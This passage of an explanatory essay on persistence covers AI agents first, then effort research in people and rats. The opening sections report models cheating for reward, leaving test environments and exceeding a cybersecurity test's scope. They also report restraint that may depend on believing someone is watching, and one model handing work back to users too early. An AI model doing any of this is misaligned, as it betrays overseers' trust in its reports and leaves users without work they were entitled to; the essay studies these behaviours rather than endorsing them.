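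Later models continued the trend, though not on every measure. When Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 5 in June, it reported that the model was less aligned than the more capable Opus and Mythos models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, reports how often the model cheated during training. In a large group of coding tasks, it earned reward by cheating in about 0.06% of episodes, compared with 0.12–0.44% for earlier Claude models. Attempts were far more common. On the tasks it shared with recent models, a classifier flagged attempted cheating in between 20% and 28% of every model's episodes, with the new model lowest. Each model trained on a different mix of tasks, which may explain part of the difference.

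The same card gives an example of restraint that depended on difficulty. Anthropic found that about half of its computer-use training environments rewarded cheating or left room for it. It had missed this partly because it had checked the environments with older models, which couldn't find some of the shortcuts. The newer model found them, and training rewarded it for using them. Anthropic removed the affected environments from future runs. It also lists impossible tasks as a blind spot in its wider audit of the model's behaviour.

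*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) reports further gains in coding and reasoning. *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026) notes that the new model was also less inclined to leave its test environment. An outside test in November supports part of this account. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), peralice gave models tempting shortcuts. Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time on average, and Opus 5.5, the next lowest, about 30%.

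In one of these situations, peralice added a line to the prompt saying that the environment was part of a test of agents' behaviour. Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. The line didn't make the shortcut any harder to take. If Fable 5.2 held back because it thought someone was watching, its restraint is more like avoiding a fine than an objective cost, and it might disappear where the model expects no one to check. But the model may also have inferred from the line that the user didn't want the shortcut. The work took only a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative.

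Anthropic's own audit leaves the same question open. It found signs that awareness of being tested had shaped a choice in 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1 (cheema, 2026, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*). Anthropic did not report whether this awareness made the model behave better or by how much.

Some evidence also clearly contradicts a steady improvement. Like the OpenAI agents in the July 2026 incident, Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope of a cybersecurity test. It did so in 9 of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

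### A forbidden tool in the office

If a forbidden route takes almost no effort, difficulty can't explain why an agent refuses it. Xu and Wu (2026), in *Low Reasoning Effort Is Enough for Routine Office Work by Language-Model Agents*, gave 14 routine jobs, such as processing invoices and refunds, to two versions of GPT-5.6. The goal was to complete every item in a short queue, but one item could not be completed under the rules, which required the agent to set it aside. The agent also had a tool that would complete that item, but the rules forbade using it. Each version ran at the lowest and highest reasoning settings compared, for 840 runs in total.

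No agent used the forbidden tool in any run. The lower setting used about 43% fewer output tokens and led to the same decisions.

Most of these runs are weaker evidence than the total suggests. In 280 of them, the tool didn't count towards the target, so the agent had nothing to gain from using it. In many others, the agent never learned that the tool counted, or learned this only after setting it aside. The agent faced the full temptation in only 30 runs, where it was told that the tool counted before it was too late to use it. With no violations in 30 runs, the true rate could still be as high as about 10%. And 28 of the 30 runs used the higher reasoning setting, so the study provides little evidence about how an agent that reasons less would respond.

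Still, this differs sharply from ImpossibleBench. The office rules named the forbidden tool and gave the agent an acceptable way to deal with the blocked item. In the model's terms, the objective cost was clear and the outside option was good. The study didn't vary either, so we can't tell which mattered more.

### Handing back work too soon

A good outside option can also make an agent stop when it should carry on. Xu and Wu (2026), in *MCP Error Messages Written for Developers Hurt the Most Capable Agents Most*, studied what agents do when a software tool fails. In one group of tasks, the agent's login had expired. It had permission to log in again, and it had both a login tool and the details it had used earlier, so the repair took two calls. Some error messages gave only the cause of the failure. Others added an instruction to run a command in a terminal, which the agent didn't have.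 These are the shares of tasks on which each model recovered:

| Model | Cause only | Cause and unusable command |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 76% | 58% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 92% | 57% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 85% | 46% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 83% | 57% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 75% | 6% |

GPT-6 Astra, the largest model in the newest generation at the time, lost far more than the others. In 48 of its 68 runs without a repair, it left the problem to the user in its final message. It was clearly able to recover, since it usually did so when the message it received gave only the cause.

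Xu and Wu think that Astra took the instruction too literally. It may have concluded that the command was the only repair that would work, which would lower its estimate of p for the login tool. Or it may have treated any other repair as unauthorised, which is an objective cost. OpenAI's guidance for developers also suggests a higher W, because it describes Astra as more likely than earlier models to come back for review before the work is finished. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations, but under any of them a more capable model can give up sooner on a task it could easily finish.

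Astra was not always the most likely to stop. When a tool had reached its usage limit and the message said to wait before retrying, all five models gave up in at least 89% of runs, and Astra did so least often. The agents had no way to wait, but repeating the call would have worked immediately. When the message named the call to repeat, Astra recovered in 89% of runs. In the other group of tasks, naming the login tool brought Astra's recovery rate back up from 6% to 75%.

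## Ability and giving up in people and animals

AI models differ in so many ways that it is hard to tell why one keeps trying longer than another. Researchers who study people and animals can offer every subject the same reward and vary only the effort needed to get it.

### How hard people try

The psychologist Jack Brehm's *motivational intensity theory* starts from the idea that people avoid wasting effort. They put in as much as a task needs, so they try harder as it gets harder. They stop trying when success looks impossible or would take more effort than it is worth. Gendolla, Wright and Richter (2019), in *Advancing Issues in Motivation Intensity Research*, give the example of someone who is willing to lift a certain weight for $10. Raising the offer to $20 or $30 increases the most effort this person is willing to make, but it shouldn't make them pull any harder, because the weight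 is no heavier.

That upper limit is the abandonment threshold, V, when enough effort guarantees success. But the theory is about how hard someone tries at a given moment, while the detour-cost model is about how long they continue after setbacks.

To test the theory, researchers need to measure effort. Asking people is unreliable because they may want to look hard-working or may not know how hard they are trying. Scores are unreliable too, since a weaker solver has to work harder for the same result. Most researchers in this field therefore measure how the heart responds. The purest measure is the *pre-ejection period*, the time between the start of the heart's electrical signal to contract and the opening of the valve into the aorta. It is about 100 milliseconds at rest and gets shorter as people try harder. Systolic blood pressure, the peak pressure in the arteries, is a common substitute.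 In a typical study, participants rest for about ten minutes and then work on a task for about five, and researchers record how much the measure changes from rest to task.

In a 2008 experiment by Richter, Friedrich and Gendolla, effort rose on both measures as a memory task went from easy to hard, then fell when the task became impossible. *Does a difficult memory span task increase cardiovascular reactivity* confirmed with larger groups that people respond more strongly to a hard memory task than to an easy one, but didn't test for the drop.

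Eubanks, Wright and Williams (2002) also varied the reward, offering people either $10 or $100 for success at a memory task. With $100 on offer, heart rate rose steadily from the very easy level to the very difficult one, whereas with $10 it rose at first but fell at the two hardest levels. The larger reward therefore seems to have raised the difficulty at which people withdrew effort, as the model predicts. However, the effect was clearest in heart rate, which Gendolla and colleagues consider a less suitable measure of effort than the other two.

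### When ability varies

Rex Wright extended Brehm's theory to differences in ability. Suppose a task of difficulty D takes effort D/k, and people refuse it if that effort is more than V. These are the efforts that three people would make:

| Difficulty D | Less able (k = 1, V = 10) | More able (k = 2, V = 10) | Keener (k = 1, V = 20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| 8 | 8 | 4 | 8 |
| 15 | gives up | 7.5 | 15 |
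| 25 | gives up | gives up | gives up |

The more able person and the keener one have the same kV, so they accept the same tasks, but the keener one works twice as hard at each.

The less able person also works harder than the more able one on the two easier tasks, but less hard on the third. A difference in keenness alone couldn't produce this reversal, because the keener person would work at least as hard as the other on every task.

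Wright (1994), in *Interactive Influence of Self-Reported Ability and Avoidant Task Demand*, looked for this pattern in people who described themselves as good or bad at maths. They could avoid a noise by doing well on a set of problems, which the researchers described as easy, difficult or extremely difficult. Just before starting, people who said they were bad at maths had a larger rise in systolic blood pressure for the difficult problems than for the easy or extremely difficult ones. Among people who said they were good at maths, the rise tended to keep growing with difficulty. Compared with this group, those who said they were bad at maths had a larger rise for the difficult problems and tended to have a smaller rise for the extremely difficult ones.

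The table shows this pattern, although the reversal at the top was only a tendency. The two groups may also have differed in how much they minded the noise. Nobody had tried a problem yet, so the experiment shows who was getting ready to make an effort but not who would have given up after failing.

Wright, Martin and Bland (2003) made people less able by tiring them. Participants did an easy or a difficult counting task, and could then win a prize for reaching either a low or a high standard in mental arithmetic. Tired people had a stronger blood pressure response than fresh people when the standard was low, and a weaker one when it was high. This experiment is closer to a direct test because the researchers controlled who was tired and kept the prize the same. If tiredness had only made the prize less attractive, tired people wouldn't have tried harder at the low standard.

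Müller, Klein-Flügge and colleagues (2021), in *Neural and computational mechanisms of momentary fatigue and persistence in effort-based choice*, found that two kinds of fatigue rise and fall on different timescales, and that both make people less willing to work for a reward. So someone might refuse a detour they would have taken an hour earlier and would take again after a rest. The basic model leaves this out because it holds each cost fixed.

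There is more doubt about why a demanding task should leave people less able to do the next one. Confidence has fallen in one explanation, that self-control draws on a limited resource, and some researchers have concluded that it should be abandoned. Wright has argued for keeping and developing it. The blood pressure results don't depend on that explanation, but they do depend on the first task having made the second one harder.

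Gendolla and colleagues conclude that the ability extension has ample support, though all three have spent years developing this line of research. They also report an exception, a 2016 experiment in which blood pressure responses rose with the difficulty of a memory task in healthy older adults but stayed low throughout in patients with mild cognitive impairment. The patients may have found even the easiest version too hard, which would fit the theory. But a strong response to the easy version would also have fit, so researchers can't rule anything out unless they separately measure how hard the task seems to each person.

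### When nobody knows how hard it will be

If people don't know how difficult a task is, they can't match their effort to its difficulty. The theory predicts that their effort will then depend on the value of success. *Affective Influences on the Intensity of Mental Effort*, a 2025 review of 25 years of research, still treats this as a special case. Researchers can use such tasks to compare how much people want something.

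Richter and Gendolla (2006) offered people an attractive or an unattractive poster for succeeding at a memory task. When participants didn't know how much they would have to memorise, the attractive poster produced a stronger blood pressure response. When they knew the task was short and easy, the type of poster made no difference to the response.

In studies where the difficulty of a task was clear, people with depressive symptoms tried harder than others on easy tasks and less hard on difficult ones, as people of lower ability do. When the difficulty was unclear, they responded much less to a monetary reward than others did. So they seem to find tasks harder and to care less about the money, and either could make them give up early.

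### How much work a rat will do for food

Researchers can set the amount of work directly when they test animals. In a *progressive-ratio* test, an animal presses a lever for food, and each reward takes more presses than the last. The point where the animal stops is the *breakpoint*. In *Characterisation of behaviours relevant to apathy syndrome in the aged male rat* (2024), the nth reward took about 5e^(0.2n) − 5 presses, which is 1 press for the first reward, 32 for the tenth and 268 for the twentieth. The breakpoint was the last requirement a rat completed before it went five minutes without pressing.

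If a reward is worth V to a rat and each press takes effort e, in the same units, the rat should stop when the next reward takes more than V/e presses. Wanting the food twice as much therefore raises this limit, called the breakpoint, by the same amount as finding pressing half as tiring. In *Dopamine, Effort-Based Choice, and Behavioral Economics*, Salamone, Correa and colleagues (2018) accordingly warn against treating breakpoints as a measure of how rewarding something is. For example, placing the lever higher lowers the breakpoint even though the food is the same.

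An outside option has a similar effect. When the researchers put ordinary chow on the floor of the chamber, eight rats that had been working for tastier pellets pressed the lever much less. The pellets were as good as before, but the rats could now stop pressing and still eat.

### Dopamine and effort

John Salamone and others have used such tests to study dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain. Salamone thinks dopamine mainly affects how much work an animal will do to get food. Many scientists have instead described it as a signal of reward, which might suggest that an animal with less dopamine would want food less.

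In one experiment, rats chose between the two arms of a T-shaped maze. One arm held four pellets behind a barrier they had to climb, and the other held two pellets with no barrier. Drugs or brain injections that interfered with dopamine made the rats choose the two pellets more often. With no barrier, the same rats mostly chose the four pellets. They also climbed the barrier when the other arm was empty, so they could still climb and still wanted food.

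A higher effort cost would explain all of this. Suppose each pellet is worth 1 and the effort cost of climbing is normally 1. Climbing for four pellets leaves the rat with 3, which is better than the 2 it gets from the other arm without climbing. If the effort cost rises to 3, climbing leaves it with only 1, so it should take the two pellets. If the other arm is empty, it should still climb, because 1 is better than 0.

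But these choices would change in the same way if the cost of climbing stayed at 1 and each pellet were worth a third as much. The rat would then get 1/3 from climbing for four pellets and 2/3 from taking the two in the open arm. It would still prefer four pellets to two when there was no barrier, and it would still climb when the other arm was empty. So we can't tell from the maze whether the treatment makes work harder or food less attractive.

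Feeding tests can help separate these explanations. When both foods were free, low doses of dopamine-blocking drugs changed neither how much rats ate in total nor which food they preferred. In a similar experiment with sugar solutions, a drug that depletes dopamine made rats work less for the sweeter solution without changing their preference for it or their facial and bodily reactions to the taste of sugar.

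Randall, Pardo and colleagues (2012), in *Dopaminergic Modulation of Effort-Related Choice Behavior*, gave 32 hungry rats a choice in each 30-minute session: press a lever for their preferred high-carbohydrate pellets, or eat ordinary chow from the floor without pressing. The first 15 pellets took one press each, the next 15 took two each, and so on. If a rat went two minutes without earning a pellet, the lever stopped working.

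The rats received haloperidol, which blocks one type of dopamine receptor, at 0.025, 0.05 or 0.1 milligrams per kilogram of body weight, or an injection without the drug. Every rat received all four treatments, each in a different week. At the highest dose they pressed less and stopped at a lower number of presses per pellet, but ate as much chow as before. The two lower doses had no clear effect.

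Randall and colleagues compared this with other ways of changing the rats' behaviour:

| Treatment | Lever pressing | Chow eaten |
|---|---|---|
| Haloperidol (blocks dopamine) | Less | No clear change |
| Feeding the rats beforehand | Less | Less |
| AM251 (suppresses appetite) | Less | Less |
| MSX-3 (blocks adenosine, which often opposes dopamine) | More | Less |

The first three treatments can't be distinguished by breakpoint alone. Feeding the rats beforehand made all food less attractive, whereas haloperidol seems to have affected only the food they had to work for. The effect of MSX-3 is what we would expect if the drug made pressing easier, since the rats earned more pellets and needed less chow.

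One weakness is that the rats were already eating 7 to 8 grams of chow, close to the most they could eat in half an hour, so their intake could not rise much. The four rats that normally pressed most did eat 3 to 6 grams more on haloperidol. The test would still have shown a fall in appetite, as it did when the rats had eaten beforehand.

The rats also differed greatly in how much they pressed. On the final day, the half that pressed more averaged 812 presses and the other half 116. On this schedule, a rat that pressed 812 times would reach the pellets that required ten presses each, and one that pressed 116 times would reach those that required four. The rats that pressed more had more of a chemical marker of dopamine signalling in one part of the brain. But the researchers measured it 90 minutes after a session, so the extra pressing may have caused the difference.

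There are other possible explanations. A drug that made rats slower or weaker would also make pressing harder, and the price rule doesn't distinguish between a rat that finds the lever harder to press and one that minds the work more. A high requirement also delays the food, so a rat may be avoiding the wait rather than the work. But at least one experiment controlled for delay and found that blocking dopamine still made rats choose the option with more work less often.

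More dopamine activity may favour the better reward that is harder to reach, both for rats pressing a lever and for people playing the milk-collecting game. This would explain why people on the dopamine drug left poor fields sooner, even though leaving looks like giving up. They had to travel to reach a better field, whereas a rat that left the lever had food within reach. It is less clear that this applies to thinking. In one rat study, blocking dopamine reduced choices of options that took more physical effort, but not of options that took more mental effort.

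### Sticking to a goal once chosen

The price rule doesn't account for commitment. If Ana is choosing between two dinners, it shouldn't matter whether she learns how far away they are before or after she decides. But the order did matter in an experiment by Chu and Schulz (2022). Adults and children chose between two goals and learned what each would require either before or after choosing. Those who had already chosen tended to keep their goal, although they had not yet put any effort into it.

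In *The adaptive value of stubborn goals*, Holton, Niv and O’Reilly (2025) argue that stubbornly sticking to a goal can be useful. Constantly comparing every possible goal takes a lot of mental effort. Someone who decides in the morning to make lasagne can stop thinking about other recipes and work out where to buy the ingredients. Other people can also plan around the decision, so a housemate can pick up the pasta on the way home.

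A settled goal can also protect people from temptation by countering present bias. A takeaway may look much more appealing when they are standing outside it than it did that morning, so it helps not to reconsider the goal at that point.

Finally, choosing a goal can create a reason to pursue it. People may start a game of football to get some exercise or see their friends, but once they are playing, they want to score. A child may work hard to build a tower of blocks and then happily knock it down.

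We could fit the first two benefits into the detour-cost model by adding a penalty for reconsidering, or by allowing for the chance that later choices will be worse. The third doesn't fit the basic model, because V rises after the agent has chosen the goal.

In a 2024 experiment by Holton and colleagues, people worked towards a goal while its value and the values of the alternatives changed independently. As they progressed, they paid less attention to the alternatives but still responded when their own goal lost value. The most committed people were also the worst at reporting what they had seen of the other goals, so some of them may have persisted because they hadn't noticed a better option, rather than because they had considered and rejected one.

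People may also be stubborn about a goal but flexible about how to reach it. A cook who can't find lasagne sheets may drive to another shop without considering another recipe. This is much like William James's idea of a fixed end and varying means, but a cook following the price rule would compare the drive with making curry instead.

### The pull of progress

Progress is often a good reason to continue, because less of the work remains. Aenugu and O'Doherty (2025), in *Building momentum*, used an online game to test whether progress affects people more than it should. Players collected cat, hat and car tokens, and earned 10 points for each complete set of seven. In each round they tried for one kind of token. They could switch at any time without losing the tokens they had collected.

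The odds changed after each block of 30 rounds. In an 80–20 block, for example, players had an 80% chance of getting one kind of token when they tried for it, and a 20% chance for each of the others. They knew when a new block started but had to discover which token had the best odds.

Suppose a player has five cats and one hat. The price of finishing a set, measured in rounds, is the number of tokens still needed divided by the chance of getting one:

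| Chance of getting a token | Rounds to finish the cats | Rounds to finish the hats |
|---|---|---|
| Cats 20%, hats 80% | 2/0.2 = 10 | 6/0.8 = 7.5 |
| Cats 40%, hats 60% | 2/0.4 = 5 | 6/0.6 = 10 |

To finish a set as soon as possible, the player should try for hats in the first case and cats in the second. So sticking with the set nearest completion is sometimes right, even when another set has better odds.

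The researchers therefore compared people with a program that estimated how soon it could finish each set. In about 40% of rounds, the program chose a set other than the one with the most progress. In those rounds, people chose the set with the most progress more often than the one the program chose. The program also completed more sets than people did, especially when the odds were very unequal. When the odds were closer, at 60–40 or 55–45, people did about as well.

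In another version, players knew whether they were in an 80–20, 70–30 or 60–40 block, but not which token had the best odds. They did better than players without this information but still favoured past progress too much, so not knowing the odds can explain only part of the bias. Aenugu says in Caltech's *What Makes Us Persist Toward Long-Term Goals?* that people are not "doomed to persist".

Aenugu and O'Doherty suggest that people judge a goal by its *momentum*:

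momentum = share of the goal completed × current rate of progress

In the 80–20 example, the cats have a momentum of 5/7 × 0.2 ≈ 0.14 and the hats 1/7 × 0.8 ≈ 0.11. A player who follows momentum would stick with the cats, although the hats would take fewer rounds to finish. In the full model, players also learn the rate of progress gradually, so a goal can stay attractive for some time after its odds have fallen.

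A further experiment used sets of four, six and eight tokens. Someone with two tokens out of four and someone with six out of eight both need two more, but the second has completed a larger share. The momentum model fitted people's choices better than models based on the expected time to finish, but it did not account for some patterns, such as players' reluctance to pursue the six-token set in some blocks.

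When players had no information about the odds, the momentum model described 72% of them better than a simpler strategy of finding the best odds and sticking with them. When players had this information, the share fell to 58%, and those who fitted the simpler strategy completed more sets.

Momentum is easier to calculate than the expected time to finish each goal. In simulations, using momentum worked almost as well as using expected time when the odds drifted gradually, and did worse only when they changed suddenly, as they did in the experiment. The bias may therefore be a useful shortcut, even though the game was designed to make it fail.

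### Sunk costs

People may also persist because they have already spent a lot. Kleinberg, Oren and colleagues (2021), in *Stochastic Model for Sunk Cost Bias*, represent this by adding a charge for quitting. If an agent has already spent K, quitting feels like a loss of λK, where λ measures the strength of the bias. For a single remaining attempt, the agent continues if:

pV − c > −λK

Dividing by p gives:

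c/p < V + λK/p

The abandonment threshold now rises from V as the agent spends more, and it rises most when the next attempt is unlikely to work.

Their example is a slot machine that pays $10 with probability 1/3. The first round costs $3 and the next costs $4, so the prices of success are $9 and $12. An unbiased player should play once and stop. But a player with λ = 1/3 who has lost $3 feels that quitting would cost $1, while another round loses only about $0.67 on average, so they play again.

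If the machine kept offering rounds at $4, this player would never quit before winning, because every loss makes quitting feel worse while the average loss from one more round stays the same. The player would spend $11 on average to win $10, even though they would expect each round to be their last.

The same bias that makes one player persist for too long can stop a player who foresees it from starting. This player knows that they will play the second round if they lose the first, and that the two together lose about $0.11 on average. They therefore refuse to play at all, and miss a first round that is worth $0.33 by itself.

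Greater capability reduces this danger. If all costs fell by a factor of 1.2, the second round would break even and the player would have a smaller past loss to justify. In this model, someone who has struggled with a task may therefore be more reluctant to leave it than someone who finds it easy.

Past spending is sometimes relevant. If we don't know how long a project will take, the time already spent on it may help us estimate how much remains. Kleinberg and colleagues leave such cases out.

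Sunk costs can't explain the experiment in which people kept a goal after merely choosing it. They had spent nothing, so K was 0 and quitting should have carried no extra penalty. Sunk costs also don't easily explain the token game, where players kept their tokens if they switched and often returned to a set they had left. Aenugu and O'Doherty also accounted for a tendency to repeat earlier choices, and adding momentum still improved the model's fit.

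An experiment could test the two explanations against each other more directly. Suppose a player has collected five cats in 6 rounds and five hats in 25, and the odds for both are now the same. Under the price rule, the player has no reason to prefer either set. The same is true under momentum once the player has learned the new odds. A player who cared about sunk costs would go for the hats.
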